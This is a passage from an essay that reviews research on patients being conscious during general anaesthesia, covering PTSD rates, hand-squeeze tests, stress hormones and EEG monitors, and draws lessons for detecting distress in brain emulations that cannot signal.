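Even so, the link between distress and later harm is probably real. Aceto, Perilli and colleagues (2013), in *Update on post-traumatic stress syndrome after anesthesia*, reviewed seven other studies and found that later psychological problems were significantly correlated only with acute emotions such as fear and panic, helplessness, and being unable to communicate, and not with pain. But the size of the effect in NAP5 is too uncertain to apply to other groups of patients, let alone to emulations.

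### Why the published rates run from 0 to 71%

Surgery can be traumatic even when the anaesthetic works, so researchers need to compare aware patients with similar patients who were not aware. Leslie, Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Posttraumatic stress disorder in aware patients from the B-aware trial*, tried to follow up the 13 patients with confirmed awareness from an earlier trial. They matched each survivor with four controls by age, sex, hospital, and type and date of surgery. According to Pandit and colleagues, five of seven aware patients developed PTSD, against three of 25 controls. If awareness made no difference, a gap this wide would arise about once in 200 times. But with only seven aware patients, the true rate of PTSD among such patients could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

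*Psychological sequelae of surgery in a prospective cohort of patients* (Whitlock, Rodebaugh and colleagues, 2015) followed up people from three trials in the United States and Canada, typically two years after surgery. On a symptom checklist, 43% of patients who had been aware during surgery scored above the cut-off, compared with 16% of the others. A high score calls for a fuller assessment but is not a diagnosis. When the researchers also required a range of symptoms broad enough for a diagnosis, the figures fell to 14% and 7.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other risk factors included poor social support, earlier PTSD symptoms, a belief that one's life was in danger, and dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings).

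Two studies with much longer follow-up reached opposite results. *Awareness under anesthesia and the development of posttraumatic stress disorder* (2001) found PTSD in nine of 16 people about 18 years after the awareness they reported. Medical News Today describes a Finnish study by Tanja Laukkala and colleagues that found no PTSD among nine people after about 17 years.

| Study | Who took part | What researchers measured | Aware | Not aware |
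|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie and colleagues | Confirmed cases from a trial | PTSD | 5 of 7 | 3 of 25 |
| Whitlock and colleagues | Definite or possible cases from three trials | Symptoms above a cut-off | 15 of 35 | 29 of 184 |
| Whitlock and colleagues | The same people | Symptoms consistent with a diagnosis | 5 of 35 | 14 of 184 |
| *Awareness under anesthesia and the development of posttraumatic stress disorder* | People who reported a past episode | PTSD | 9 of 16 | 0 of 10 |
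| Laukkala and colleagues | Documented cases from earlier studies | PTSD | 0 of 9 | No significant difference |

Differences in recruitment probably explain much of the disagreement. People who are still suffering have more reason to answer a researcher's advertisement or report an old episode. Laukkala's team instead followed up patients whom earlier studies had identified. Those patients had also received psychological support and an explanation of what had happened, which may have protected them. Chance also matters in groups this small. Even if a quarter of such patients developed PTSD, a study of nine would find no cases about one time in 13.

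Reported rates also depend on when patients are assessed and which symptoms are counted. *Post-Anesthesia Awareness and PTSD Risk*, a recent review of eight studies, includes a group of obstetric patients in which 33% of those who had been aware received a provisional diagnosis of PTSD after 30 days. Some of them may have recovered since. *Awareness during anesthesia*, a review of published cases, gives a figure of 22%, but this covers late psychological symptoms of any kind.

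Pandit and colleagues cite a pooled rate of about 15%, close to Whitlock's 14%. This is a reasonable estimate of how many patients who remember being awake develop diagnosable PTSD, though some of them would have developed it after surgery even if they had not been awake.

### Patients in the emergency department

Emergency doctors often give a blocker before putting a breathing tube into a critically ill patient. *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Fuller, Driver and colleagues, 2023) summarises three American studies of patients who received a blocker and survived. The proportions who remembered being paralysed were 3.3% (10 of 306), 4.1% (13 of 314) and 7.4% (66 of 886). The usual estimate for operating theatres is 0.1–0.2%. A systematic review, *Awareness with paralysis in mechanically ventilated patients*, also found much higher rates in emergency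 departments and intensive care, but urged caution because the studies were few and varied.

The drugs' timing is one likely cause. Rocuronium can paralyse someone for up to 150 minutes, compared with about five for suxamethonium. Between 20% and 45% of emergency patients receive no sedation or pain relief after the tube goes in, and up to a quarter wait at least 50 minutes for sedation. Fuller and colleagues link this to the paralysis, because patients who cannot show pain or fear tend to receive less sedation and receive it later.

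Of the 23 aware patients in the two smaller studies, 19 had received rocuronium. The largest study, however, found no link between rocuronium and awareness, and instead linked awareness to the patient's mental state before intubation.

The ED-AWARENESS-2 trial should help settle this. Five emergency departments start with their usual practice, and every six months one of them switches to suxamethonium as the default. The researchers plan to enrol 3,090 patients and measure PTSD symptoms 30 and 180 days after they leave hospital. Recruitment began in June 2023, and the team expected to finish in September 2026. The registry entry, Washington University School of Medicine's *The ED-AWARENESS-2 Trial*, still listed the trial as recruiting in June 2026. Because follow-up takes six months, the full results on trauma are unlikely before 2027.

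Even a successful trial may not isolate the effect of paralysis on trauma. Between 25% and 35% of people who survive a critical illness develop PTSD, and most of them do not remember being paralysed.

### What fear does to a memory

People normally remember the gist of an event and lose most of the sensory detail. Pandit and colleagues explain that extreme fear can change what the brain stores, leaving a detailed memory that the person cannot easily control. Recalling the event then feels like reliving it.

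One hypothesis is that emotional arousal strengthens memory through the amygdala, a deep brain structure important for fear. Alkire, Gruver and colleagues (2008) tested how the anaesthetic sevoflurane affects this in *Neuroimaging analysis of an anesthetic gas that blocks human emotional memory*. They showed volunteers emotional and neutral pictures while the volunteers breathed either a placebo or a dose of sevoflurane too low to put them to sleep. Bownds (2008) reports on his blog that, a week later, people who had breathed the placebo, 0.1% or 0.2% sevoflurane remembered the emotional pictures better than the neutral ones. At 0.25%, this advantage had disappeared.

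A small difference in the amount of hypnotic might therefore affect whether a frightening episode leaves an unusually strong memory. This could help explain why patients who received a blocker by mistake, with no anaesthetic, had such severe after-effects. But upsetting pictures are less frightening than believing that one is about to die, and it might take a higher dose to stop fear that intense from strengthening the memory.

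Memories of awareness can also take days or weeks to surface. In the Swedish study by Sandin and colleagues, interviewers identified six cases in the recovery area, seven more one to three days after surgery, and another five after one to two weeks. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this happens because the patient regains consciousness at least twice, during surgery and again in recovery. Waking in recovery makes more sense, so at first it is easier to remember. As that memory fades, the earlier one becomes easier to retrieve.

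The patient may also have trouble connecting the memory to the operation. One woman forgot during her Caesarean section that she was having an operation and believed somebody was raping her. The memory came back gradually over the following months.

Many delayed memories of awareness are emotionally neutral. Some psychologists think people repress traumatic memories and recover them much later, but this theory is very controversial and doesn't explain the neutral memories.

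### Responding and then forgetting

Low doses of anaesthetic can prevent lasting memory without preventing experience. Sedated people can hold a conversation and recognise a word from a few minutes earlier, yet be unable to recall it after fully waking. In studies using the isolated forearm technique, some surgical patients follow quite complex instructions and later remember nothing. *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia – a narrative review* (2018) found no evidence that responding without recall has psychological consequences.

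That is only mildly reassuring, because the brain can store things a person cannot consciously recall. In one experiment, researchers played words such as "tractor" to anaesthetised patients. When later asked for a word beginning with "tra", the patients tended to say "tractor", although they did not remember hearing it. Pandit and colleagues say that nobody knows whether such memories cause harm after surgery.

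Fear may leave a similar trace. Samuel, Kahana and colleagues (2021), in *Neurons in the primate amygdala and dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, found that monkeys formed aversive memories in 26 of 59 sessions under sedation or anaesthesia. *Implicit Memory in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder With Amnesia for the Traumatic Event* describes a man with PTSD who could not remember the accident that led to it. He might have been reacting partly to what other people told him about the accident, which makes his case hard to interpret. But it is a reason not to treat "I don't remember" as proof that someone has no after-effects.

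### Does forgotten suffering matter less?

Distress can harm someone both while it is happening and afterwards. Forgetting an episode prevents much of the later harm, so it usually reduces the total harm. It is less obvious whether forgetting makes the distress itself matter less.

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a similar case, in which surgeons give a patient curare and a drug that later erases all memory of the operation. The patient would lie still, feel everything, and wake up with no complaints. Few people would choose this combination over an anaesthetic that prevents the pain, which suggests that suffering matters even if it is later forgotten.

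But they might mind less than one would expect. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks readers to imagine an operation in which they will scream and beg the surgeon to stop, and then forget everything. Most people he asked were surprisingly indifferent. He himself pitied the person who would suffer, but no more than he would pity a stranger.

People may be indifferent to such pain more because it is past than because it is forgotten. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, which he has forgotten, or will have one hour of it later today. He would much rather have had the ten hours. He points out that people care more about future pain than past pain, and this preference doesn't show that ten hours of pain are less bad than one. If he were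 offered the same choice a week earlier, with both operations still to come, he would presumably pick the shorter one, even though he would forget either.

Death under torture is a stronger counterexample to the idea that suffering matters only if someone remembers it. The victim never remembers the torture, but nobody thinks that makes it harmless.

A more plausible argument is that memory affects how bad distress is while it lasts. Someone who remembers the past few minutes can think that the pain has gone on too long, and dread more of it. A mind that lost each moment as it passed could not do this, so it might suffer less, though it also could not remember a promise that the pain would end. But this argument applies only to memory within an episode, not to an episode that someone experiences in full and forgets the next day.

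### Saved, copied and reset

If an emulation panics during a run and its developers save its state afterwards, every copy they start from that file will remember the panic. If 15% of patients who remember being awake develop PTSD, there would be about 150 cases among a thousand such patients, but a thousand copies of one emulation would be much more alike. All of them would start with PTSD if the emulation had it when its state was saved. Otherwise, they might diverge, depending on what happened to them next. A state saved during the panic would be worse, because every copy would begin in distress.

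Developers could avoid the later harm by restoring the emulation to a state saved before the run. A complete reset would remove even memory traces that cannot be consciously recalled. Anaesthetists cannot do the same for a patient. *Isoflurane Causes Anterograde but Not Retrograde Amnesia for Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* found that the anaesthetic isoflurane stopped laboratory animals from forming new fear memories but did not erase memories formed before they received it. Anaesthetics do not seem to erase earlier memories in humans either.

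However, the reset emulation would still have been distressed during the run. If developers ran it 100 times, with five minutes of panic in each run, and reset it every time, they would cause more than eight hours of panic, and the emulation would remember none of it. They might be tempted to treat each run as harmless because the emulation always started the next one in good condition. Pandit and colleagues think reassuring a patient who may be awake is probably more important than using drugs to erase the memory afterwards.

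Philosophers disagree about whether repeating the runs would add any suffering if they were exactly identical. Some think that exact copies of a computation share one experience. Nick Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that running the same mind twice produces twice as much experience. In practice, developers usually repeat a run to change something, so the runs differ and the question doesn't arise.

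An emulation with fixed connections could not form lasting memories. It could still remember the last few seconds if it held them in ongoing activity, as brains seem to, and that might be enough for it to feel dread. An adult copy would also keep the original's memories, including any traumatic ones. But new distress would leave no lasting trace, so developers who added a voice the next day and asked the emulation how it had felt would learn nothing about the earlier run. They would need a recording of its activity during that run.

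## How many cases go unnoticed

Estimates of how often patients are conscious during general anaesthesia differ several thousandfold, depending on whether researchers wait for patients to complain, interview everyone after surgery, or ask patients to squeeze a hand during the anaesthetic.

| How researchers looked | Result | Cases per million anaesthetics | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
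| Waited for reports (NAP5) | 1 in 19,600 | 51 | Patients who remember being awake and tell hospital staff |
| Asked the next day about any problems with the anaesthetic | 1 in 6,279 | 159 | Patients who remember and think it worth mentioning |
| Held structured interviews | 1–2 in 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | Patients who remember when someone asks |
| Asked for a hand squeeze, routine care, all adults | 12 of 260 | 46,000 | Patients who respond just after the breathing tube goes in |
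| Asked for a hand squeeze, routine care, ages 18–40 | 37 of 338 | 109,000 | The same, in young adults |
| Asked for a hand squeeze, 22 studies pooled | 393 of 1,131 | 347,000 | Patients who respond at any point, often under light anaesthesia |

### Asking patients afterwards

NAP5's figure is its 141 cases divided by the roughly 2.8 million general anaesthetics that public hospitals in the United Kingdom and Ireland give each year. Odor considers the audit the most powerful study for comparing groups of patients but is cautious about its absolute rates.

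Most other studies use a version of the Brice interview, which dates from 1970. The interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing they remember on waking, and anything in between. The interviewer also asks about dreams and the most unpleasant part of the operation. According to Pandit, Wang and Andrade, studies using this method have for more than a decade consistently found 1–2 cases per 1,000.

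The number of cases found depends on when patients are interviewed. Sandin and colleagues found 18 cases in Sweden, or about 1,500 per million patients. If they had stopped after the interviews in the recovery area, they would have reported about 500 per million.

Studies that ask patients similar questions can report very different rates of awareness. Pandit and colleagues cite one that found awareness in 1% of patients using repeated structured interviews, and another that found it in 1 in 14,705 using a modified Brice questionnaire in a hospital quality programme. The second figure is nearly as low as NAP5's, so using a Brice questionnaire doesn't guarantee a high count. Perhaps staff doing a routine check ask less patiently than researchers do.

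Patients who do remember may not tell the hospital. Samuelsson and colleagues interviewed 46 patients who had been aware during anaesthesia. Of these, 85% had told somebody, but only half had told hospital staff. A third of those who spoke to staff or family met with scepticism.

Asking patients whether they were aware also produces false reports. Samuelsson's team asked more than 2,000 people, and 3.7% said they had been aware during an earlier operation. The team excluded 42% of these reports because the patient had been under regional anaesthesia or the account didn't fit. In another study, patients who had not had a general anaesthetic reported awareness as often as those who had. Researchers usually check reports against the medical notes, which removes many of these errors, but nobody knows whether Brice interviews sometimes create false memories.

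The gap between methods is much smaller for obstetric patients. Their rate in NAP5 was about 1 in 670. Odor and colleagues later questioned 3,000 British women directly and found a rate of 1 in 256. Direct questioning therefore raised the rate less than threefold, compared with about 20 to 40 times for surgery in general. Many women who wake during a caesarean section evidently report it without being asked.

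### A hand that the drug cannot reach

All these figures depend on memory. To find patients who are awake and later forget, researchers have to ask during the anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique for this purpose in the 1970s. The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2*, a protocol for one site of a large international study, sets out the steps:

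1. Before surgery, the researchers make sure that the patient can follow the commands while awake.
2. The anaesthetist gives the hypnotic. The team then inflates a blood pressure cuff on the forearm without the drip, to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic pressure, so that no blood can get past it.
3. The anaesthetist injects the blocker, which paralyses the rest of the body.
4. A researcher says the patient's name and "squeeze my hand", and the anaesthetist then inserts the breathing tube.
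5. Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher starts a longer series of commands, which takes less than two minutes.
6. The team stimulates a nerve to check that the hand can still move.
7. After 20 minutes they let the cuff down. By then too little of the drug is left in the blood to paralyse the hand.

If the patient responds, the anaesthetist decides whether to deepen the anaesthetic. The researchers hold a Brice interview within 24 hours and another after a week.

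The nerve test is essential because, if the drug has leaked past the cuff, the hand may stay still even when the patient is aware. Even with this test, the technique can miss aware patients. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, point out that some patients may hear the command but be too weak to squeeze.

### Who responds

Two international studies used the technique during ordinary care and let the anaesthetist choose the drugs. Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, tested 260 adults at six sites. Twelve responded (4.6%), and five of them squeezed a second time to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

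In that study, about 11% of patients under 40 responded to commands. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, therefore tested 338 people aged 18 to 40 and again found a rate of 11%. Women responded more often than men (13% against 6%). The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) quotes two of the commands, "squeeze my hand" and "squeeze my hand twice if you are experiencing pain". About half of those who responded indicated pain, which is roughly one in 20 of everyone tested. No one remembered the commands, although one person clearly recalled the surgery.

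The pooled figure of 35%, from a review of 22 studies by Linassi and colleagues, is a poor guide to ordinary surgery. Results ranged from none of 68 patients in one group to all 12 in another, and the reviewers classed 16 of the 34 drug combinations as light anaesthesia. Sanders's study included almost a quarter of the patients but only 12 of the 393 responders. Without it, the pooled rate would be 44%, nearly ten times what Sanders found in routine care.

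Of the 485 patients whose memory the pooled studies tested, 30 (6.2%) recalled something of the surgery.

### What a squeeze shows

Sanders and colleagues treat a response to command as a sign of connected consciousness, meaning experience of the outside world. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review of the anaesthetic's effects on the brain, distinguishes connected consciousness from consciousness in general and from responsiveness, which is visible behaviour. A dreaming patient is conscious but disconnected from the room, while a patient in awake paralysis is conscious and connected but cannot respond. Researchers disagree about whether an anaesthetised patient can respond without being conscious.

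The best reason to think that responders are conscious is that a command such as "squeeze twice if you are in pain" requires them to understand a sentence, notice how they feel and count to two. Doctors accept similar responses as evidence of consciousness after a brain injury.

Lennertz's team also included nonsense statements to check whether patients were merely reacting to a voice. Thirteen patients squeezed after a command but not after nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the words made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20, so this is modest evidence that patients understood. But the four who squeezed only after nonsense show that a squeeze is not always a response to a command.

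Pandit has proposed that patients who respond are in a distinct state, "dysanaesthesia", in which they can respond to speech while their perception is uncoupled from the surgery. He does not assume that their responses show consciousness. His main evidence for this state is that they don't use the free hand to complain. Critics reply that the responses do not fall into distinct types, and that the technique gives patients little chance to do anything more elaborate. They add that treating every response as awareness is the safest policy.

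The critics are right about safety, and the answers about pain are hard to explain if the patients feel nothing. But a patient who squeezes once on command may be much less awake than a NAP5 patient who remembers a conversation word for word, so it would be a mistake to assume that all 46,000 patients per million experience what the NAP5 patients described.

### Why patients answer but do not call out

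In the forearm studies that Pandit reviews, patients moved their fingers when told to but did not try to attract attention unprompted. About 11% made jerky movements, which did not always coincide with anything painful. He stresses that the technique has always depended on the anaesthetist giving the command, not on the patient signalling first.

This is puzzling if about half of those who respond are in pain. Pandit attributes it to the calming effect of being able to move a hand as intended, but there are more ordinary explanations. A drowsy person will often answer a question without starting a conversation, and a small amount of a hypnotic drug could have the same effect. The patients had also agreed to respond to commands, not to wave for help. In Lennertz's study, the commands began within ten seconds of the tube going in, so patients had very little time to signal first.

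Researchers may also have missed some attempts to get help. Linassi and colleagues counted an unprompted movement only if it was purposeful and suggested a wish to communicate, and a weak, confused attempt could easily look like a reflex.

### Does paralysis raise the risk?

NAP5 recorded about one report of awareness per 8,000 anaesthetics with a neuromuscular blocker and one per 136,000 without, a 17-fold difference. In Sandin's interviews, the rates were 0.18% with a blocker and 0.10% without, less than a twofold difference. Much of the gap in NAP5 may therefore come from differences in how often patients report awareness without being asked.

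| | With a blocker | Without a blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Remember awareness in an interview, per million (Sandin) | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Report it unprompted, per million (NAP5) | 125 | 7 |
| Implied share who report it | 1 in 14 | 1 in 136 |

If both sets of figures applied to the same hospitals, paralysed patients would be nearly twice as likely as unparalysed patients to remember being awake, and nearly ten times as likely to report it if they did. Most of the 17-fold difference would then come from reporting. This makes sense, because none of Sandin's four unparalysed patients had been anxious, and people seldom complain about something that did not bother them.

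The comparison is rough because the studies took place more than ten years apart in different countries, and Sandin's figures rest on 14 cases in paralysed patients and four in unparalysed ones. With so few cases, a blocker could have multiplied the true rate of remembered awareness by anything from about 0.6 to 7.5. A case-control study from Taiwan, *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, estimated that blockers multiplied the odds of awareness by 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 18. That suggests a real increase, but its size is very uncertain.

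Even a real increase in remembered awareness among patients given a blocker would not prove that paralysis wakes people. Without movement to alert the anaesthetist, an episode that began for some other reason can last long enough for the patient to remember it, so paralysis could increase the number of remembered episodes without starting any of them. Patients who receive a blocker also tend to have different operations from those who do not. In a syringe swap, however, the blocker clearly creates the problem, since the patient would otherwise have been awake but able to move.

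None of the 300 unparalysed patients whom Pandit counts responded to commands, which is the strongest apparent evidence that paralysis itself wakes patients. At the 4.6% rate in Sanders's study, about 14 of the 300 should have responded, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Pandit reports the same pattern in *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"* (2025).

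But Sanders's patients heard the commands just after a tube was placed in the windpipe, when the injected hypnotic may have been wearing off, whereas the unparalysed patients were breathing anaesthetic vapour for themselves. In Sanders's study, patients who received vapour before the tube was placed had about 80% lower odds of responding, and Lennertz and colleagues found 57% lower odds with continuous anaesthesia. A fair test would give both groups the same drugs and commands at the same moment.

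Paralysis probably causes a few episodes of awareness, hides many more, and makes some distressing enough to report. Of these effects, hiding episodes matters most for emulations without motor output, because such emulations cannot report anything.

### Why silence can mean nothing

Odor pictures awareness as a set of concentric circles. The outermost contains everyone who has surgery, and the innermost contains the few who describe their awareness straight away. The same idea can be written as a formula:

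expected reports = runs × chance of awareness × chance of memory × chance that output returns × chance of reporting

For a patient, a run is one anaesthetic. Each chance applies only to those who have passed the previous stage, so "chance of memory" means the chance that an aware patient remembers. The table uses Sanders's rate for awareness, 1,500 per million for remembered awareness, and NAP5's rate for reports.

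| | Patients | Emulation whose output never returns |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of awareness | 0.046 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Chance of memory | 0.033 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Chance that output returns | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of reporting | 0.034 | Irrelevant |
| Expected reports | About 52 | 0 |

About 46,000 of the patients are aware, 1,500 remember it and 52 report it, or one report for roughly every 900 aware patients. The number of reports is bound to be close to NAP5's 51, because the chances of memory and reporting come from dividing one study's rate by another's. If many of the squeezes were not signs of awareness, the chance of awareness would be lower and the chance of memory higher, but the expected number of reports would stay the same.

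The two routine-care studies provide a rough independent check on the estimated chance of memory. None of their 49 responders recalled the commands. If each had a 3.3% chance of remembering, there would be about a one-in-five chance that none of them did, so the estimate is plausible.

An emulation without motor output cannot report anything, so the expected number of reports is zero whether every run is full of terror or no run involves any experience. Its silence is therefore not evidence for or against awareness or suffering. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the emulation was aware should still think so after a million silent runs.

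A patient's silence is only slightly more informative. If 4.6% of patients are aware and one in 900 of those patients reports it, learning that a particular patient made no report lowers the chance that they were aware from 4.600% to about 4.595%. Anaesthetists would learn very little about awareness by counting reports, even though nearly all their patients can soon speak again.

An emulation that is given a voice only after the run still cannot report that it was aware if the developers have reset it or if it could not form lasting memories. An output during the run avoids this problem because the emulation can report an experience without having to remember it later. This is also the main advantage of the isolated forearm technique over an interview after surgery.

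### Asking an emulation

Even with an output channel that works during the run, an aware emulation may send nothing if nobody asks it a question. As an invented example, suppose an aware emulation has a 5% chance of using an open channel unprompted and an 80% chance of answering a direct command, while an emulation without awareness never signals. If the initial probability of awareness is 30%, silence on an open channel lowers it only to about 29%, while silence after a command lowers it to about 8%. Developers therefore need to prompt an emulation as well as give it a channel.

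The forearm studies are imperfect evidence that an emulation would need prompting, because traces of anaesthetic may explain why patients don't signal unprompted, and an emulation has no anaesthetic in it. But an emulation might still need prompting because it might not know that the channel exists. Patients in the forearm studies have practised squeezing a hand, while a copy of someone who never heard about the test would have no reason to try. It would learn from a command what to do and that somebody is listening.

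Developers could borrow from the clinical protocol. They could stimulate the output neurons directly to check that a signal gets through, as researchers stimulate the nerve to the hand. They could also mix in nonsense statements to find out how often the emulation responds to sound alone. They should ask about distress separately, since an emulation that responds to its name may be comfortable. They should also repeat the question, because one failure to respond may only mean that the emulation did not understand.

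Developers would have to match the waiting time to the emulation's speed. At a hundredth of normal speed, a ten-second wait gives the emulation a tenth of a second to hear the command and respond, which is too short even for an alert person. A developer who overlooked this would record a failure to respond every time.

An answer would show that the emulation had understood the question and that the channel worked. It would not settle whether the emulation has experiences, because people who doubt that software can be conscious would say that it had copied the brain's processing without the feeling.

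An emulated mouse would not understand spoken commands. Researchers could instead train the living mouse to lick when it hears a particular tone, scan its brain afterwards, and play the tone to the copy. If the copy tried to lick, they would know that it could hear, remember its training and act on it, though they still could not ask whether it was in pain.

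## Signs of distress other than movement

Doctors have tried to detect awareness or pain in paralysed patients who cannot signal with a hand by measuring their heartbeat, stress hormones and brain activity. Several signs that looked convincing turned out to depend on factors other than awareness or pain. Developers who hope to read distress directly from an emulation could make similar mistakes.

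### Heartbeat and blood pressure

Frightened people usually have a racing heart, and some sweat or cry. Anaesthetists have long watched for these signs in paralysed patients, and a checklist called the PRST score combines blood pressure, heart rate, sweating and tears. Yet most patients later found to have been awake had no such signs on record. Pandit and colleagues cite a review of 271 cases of awareness in which 20% of patients had a fast heartbeat and 18% had high blood pressure. In 61 legal claims about awareness, the figures were 7% and 15%.

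Some signs may have gone unrecorded, but drugs also suppress signs of distress. Opioids slow the heart, anaesthetic vapours lower blood pressure, and many patients take medicines that have either effect. *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block* (Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues, 2015) states that such medicines mask the PRST score in a growing share of patients. The signs can also appear in someone who is unconscious, because blood loss makes the heart race and surgery can raise blood pressure by reflex.

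A sign is useful only if it is much more common in aware patients than in unaware ones. As an invented example, suppose 20% of aware patients and 10% of unaware patients have a fast heartbeat. If 4.6% of all patients are aware, a fast heartbeat raises the chance that a patient is aware to about 9%, and a normal one lowers it to about 4%. The anaesthetist would learn little from either result.

Occasionally a bodily sign does alert the team. In one NAP5 case, nobody had turned on the anaesthetic vapour in theatre for an elderly patient's knee operation. The patient's blood pressure rose when the surgeon cut, and the team noticed and restarted the vapour. But the patient had already felt the incision as agonising pain and later had flashbacks.

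Some newer monitors combine several bodily signals into a score for nociception, the nervous system's response to harmful stimuli, which can occur without any feeling of pain. *Nociception level index variations in ICU* tested one of these scores on paralysed, deeply sedated patients in intensive care. After a painful stimulus, their average heart rate stayed at 94 beats a minute, while the score rose from about 9 to 33. A different index, which uses only the pulse, did worse in *EEG responses to standardised noxious stimulation during clinical anaesthesia*. It rose from 14 to 18 in patients without a neuromuscular blocker, but only from 25 to 26 in patients with one. The difference between those rises could easily be chance, because there were only seven stimulations in one condition and ten in the other.

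Even a reliable nociception score would not show whether a patient was suffering. The intensive care patients were so deeply sedated that they probably felt nothing, but their scores more than tripled.

### Stress hormones in premature babies

For decades, many doctors believed that newborn babies could not feel pain, and often operated on them with very little anaesthetic. One common operation in premature babies closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. According to the review *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, a report from the 1980s found that 77% of newborns having this operation received only a muscle relaxant, or a relaxant with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic.

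In 1987 Anand and colleagues published a randomised trial in 16 premature babies having surgery. All received nitrous oxide and curare, so none could struggle or cry. Half also received fentanyl, at 10 micrograms per kilogram. The researchers compared the two groups' blood hormone levels and recovery.

Babies who did not receive fentanyl had significantly higher levels of stress hormones, including adrenaline and noradrenaline, for up to 24 hours after surgery. They also needed more ventilator support and had more problems with their circulation and metabolism. In another trial, Anand's team gave 36 newborns nitrous oxide with or without the anaesthetic vapour halothane, and the babies who received halothane had a smaller hormonal response.

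The hormones are good evidence that the babies' bodies reacted strongly to surgery while they lay still, but weaker evidence that they felt pain. Unconscious adults also release stress hormones during operations, and fentanyl could suppress this response without changing what a baby feels. The babies who received fentanyl also recovered better, which weakened the case for withholding it whether or not babies feel pain. The trial had only 16 patients, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

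According to the review, Anand's studies made doctors reconsider how they anaesthetised newborns. *Anesthesia Practices for Preterm Infants*, a recent survey of 57 Nordic anaesthetists, found that fentanyl with the hypnotic thiopental was the most common way to start an anaesthetic in a premature baby. The highest fentanyl dose was ten times the lowest, so doctors evidently still disagree about how much these babies need.

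The benefit also may not extend to ventilated babies who are not having surgery. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* describes a trial in which continuous fentanyl reduced pain scores during procedures but not the prolonged pain of ventilation. More of the babies who received it were still on a ventilator after a week.

### Monitors that mistake paralysis for anaesthesia

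The brain seems a better place to look for awareness than the heart. Many anaesthetists monitor the bispectral index, which combines several features of the forehead EEG into a score. The manufacturer weighted these features using recordings from patients under various anaesthetics. Anaesthetists usually aim for a score between 40 and 60 during surgery.

Pandit cites scores as low as 44 in awake, paralysed volunteers. These volunteers were the ten anaesthesia providers who answered questions with a free hand. Their scores first dropped to around 80, then fell sharply again several minutes later. In some volunteers, the score stayed below 60 for minutes at a time. Scores did not return to their starting level until the volunteers could move.

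*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* gives a median reading of 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium, so 44 was not typical. It also quotes the researchers' finding that the raw EEG did not change, apart from losing the signals from muscles and eye movements. An older version of the monitor did even worse in 2003, when three researchers paralysed themselves. Their lowest scores ranged from 9 to 64, according to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*.

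Two competing manufacturers' monitors showed the same problem when researchers later played the ten volunteers' recordings into them. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2023) reports that the main index fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. The monitor also gave somewhat different results when they replayed the same recording. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) reports that 42% of the Conox's consciousness scores were below 60 during paralysis. Its separate index of how strongly a patient would respond to a painful stimulus also fell below 60 in 11 of 19 trials, although the volunteers were fully awake.

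These monitors may still help to prevent awareness. Blokland and colleagues cite trials in which monitoring the bispectral index reduced awareness, although with anaesthetic vapours it worked no better than measuring the vapour concentration in the patient's breath. A monitor can prompt an anaesthetist to give enough hypnotic even if it cannot detect that a patient is already awake.

### Six volunteers in three states

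Researchers usually develop an EEG measure of consciousness by comparing people who are awake with people who are asleep or anaesthetised. Awake people also have more muscle activity, some of which the electrodes pick up, so a measure could separate the two groups perfectly just by detecting that activity.

Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, tested for this problem using recordings from 2006 to 2008. The recordings come from the same research programme as Whitham's experiments on paralysed eye movements. The team had recruited ten volunteers, but four could not tolerate having an airway device in the throat while awake. The other six sat with their eyes closed in three conditions:

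1. Awake and able to move.
2. Awake and paralysed with the blocker cisatracurium.
3. Paralysed and deeply sedated with propofol.

A measure that tracks awareness should stay about the same when an awake person is paralysed, and change when a paralysed person is sedated. The researchers took two minutes of EEG from each condition and divided it into overlapping five-second segments. They trained a classifier to separate the awake, unparalysed segments from the sedated ones, then tested it on the awake, paralysed segments, which were not in its training data. Each time, they trained it on five volunteers and tested it on the sixth.

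Most measures did very well on the comparison researchers normally make, but many then failed on the paralysed volunteers.

| Measure | What it describes | Awake, paralysed segments classified as aware | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha power | Strength of waves at 8–13 cycles a second | 93% | 44–97% |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity, beta waves only | Variety of patterns at 13–26 cycles a second | 64% | 19–81% |
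| Spectral edge frequency | The frequency below which 95% of the signal's power lies | 4% | 0–39% |
| Permutation entropy | Variety in the order of the signal's rises and falls | 3% | 0–39% |
| Gamma power | Strength of waves at 26–45 cycles a second | 1% | 0–39% |
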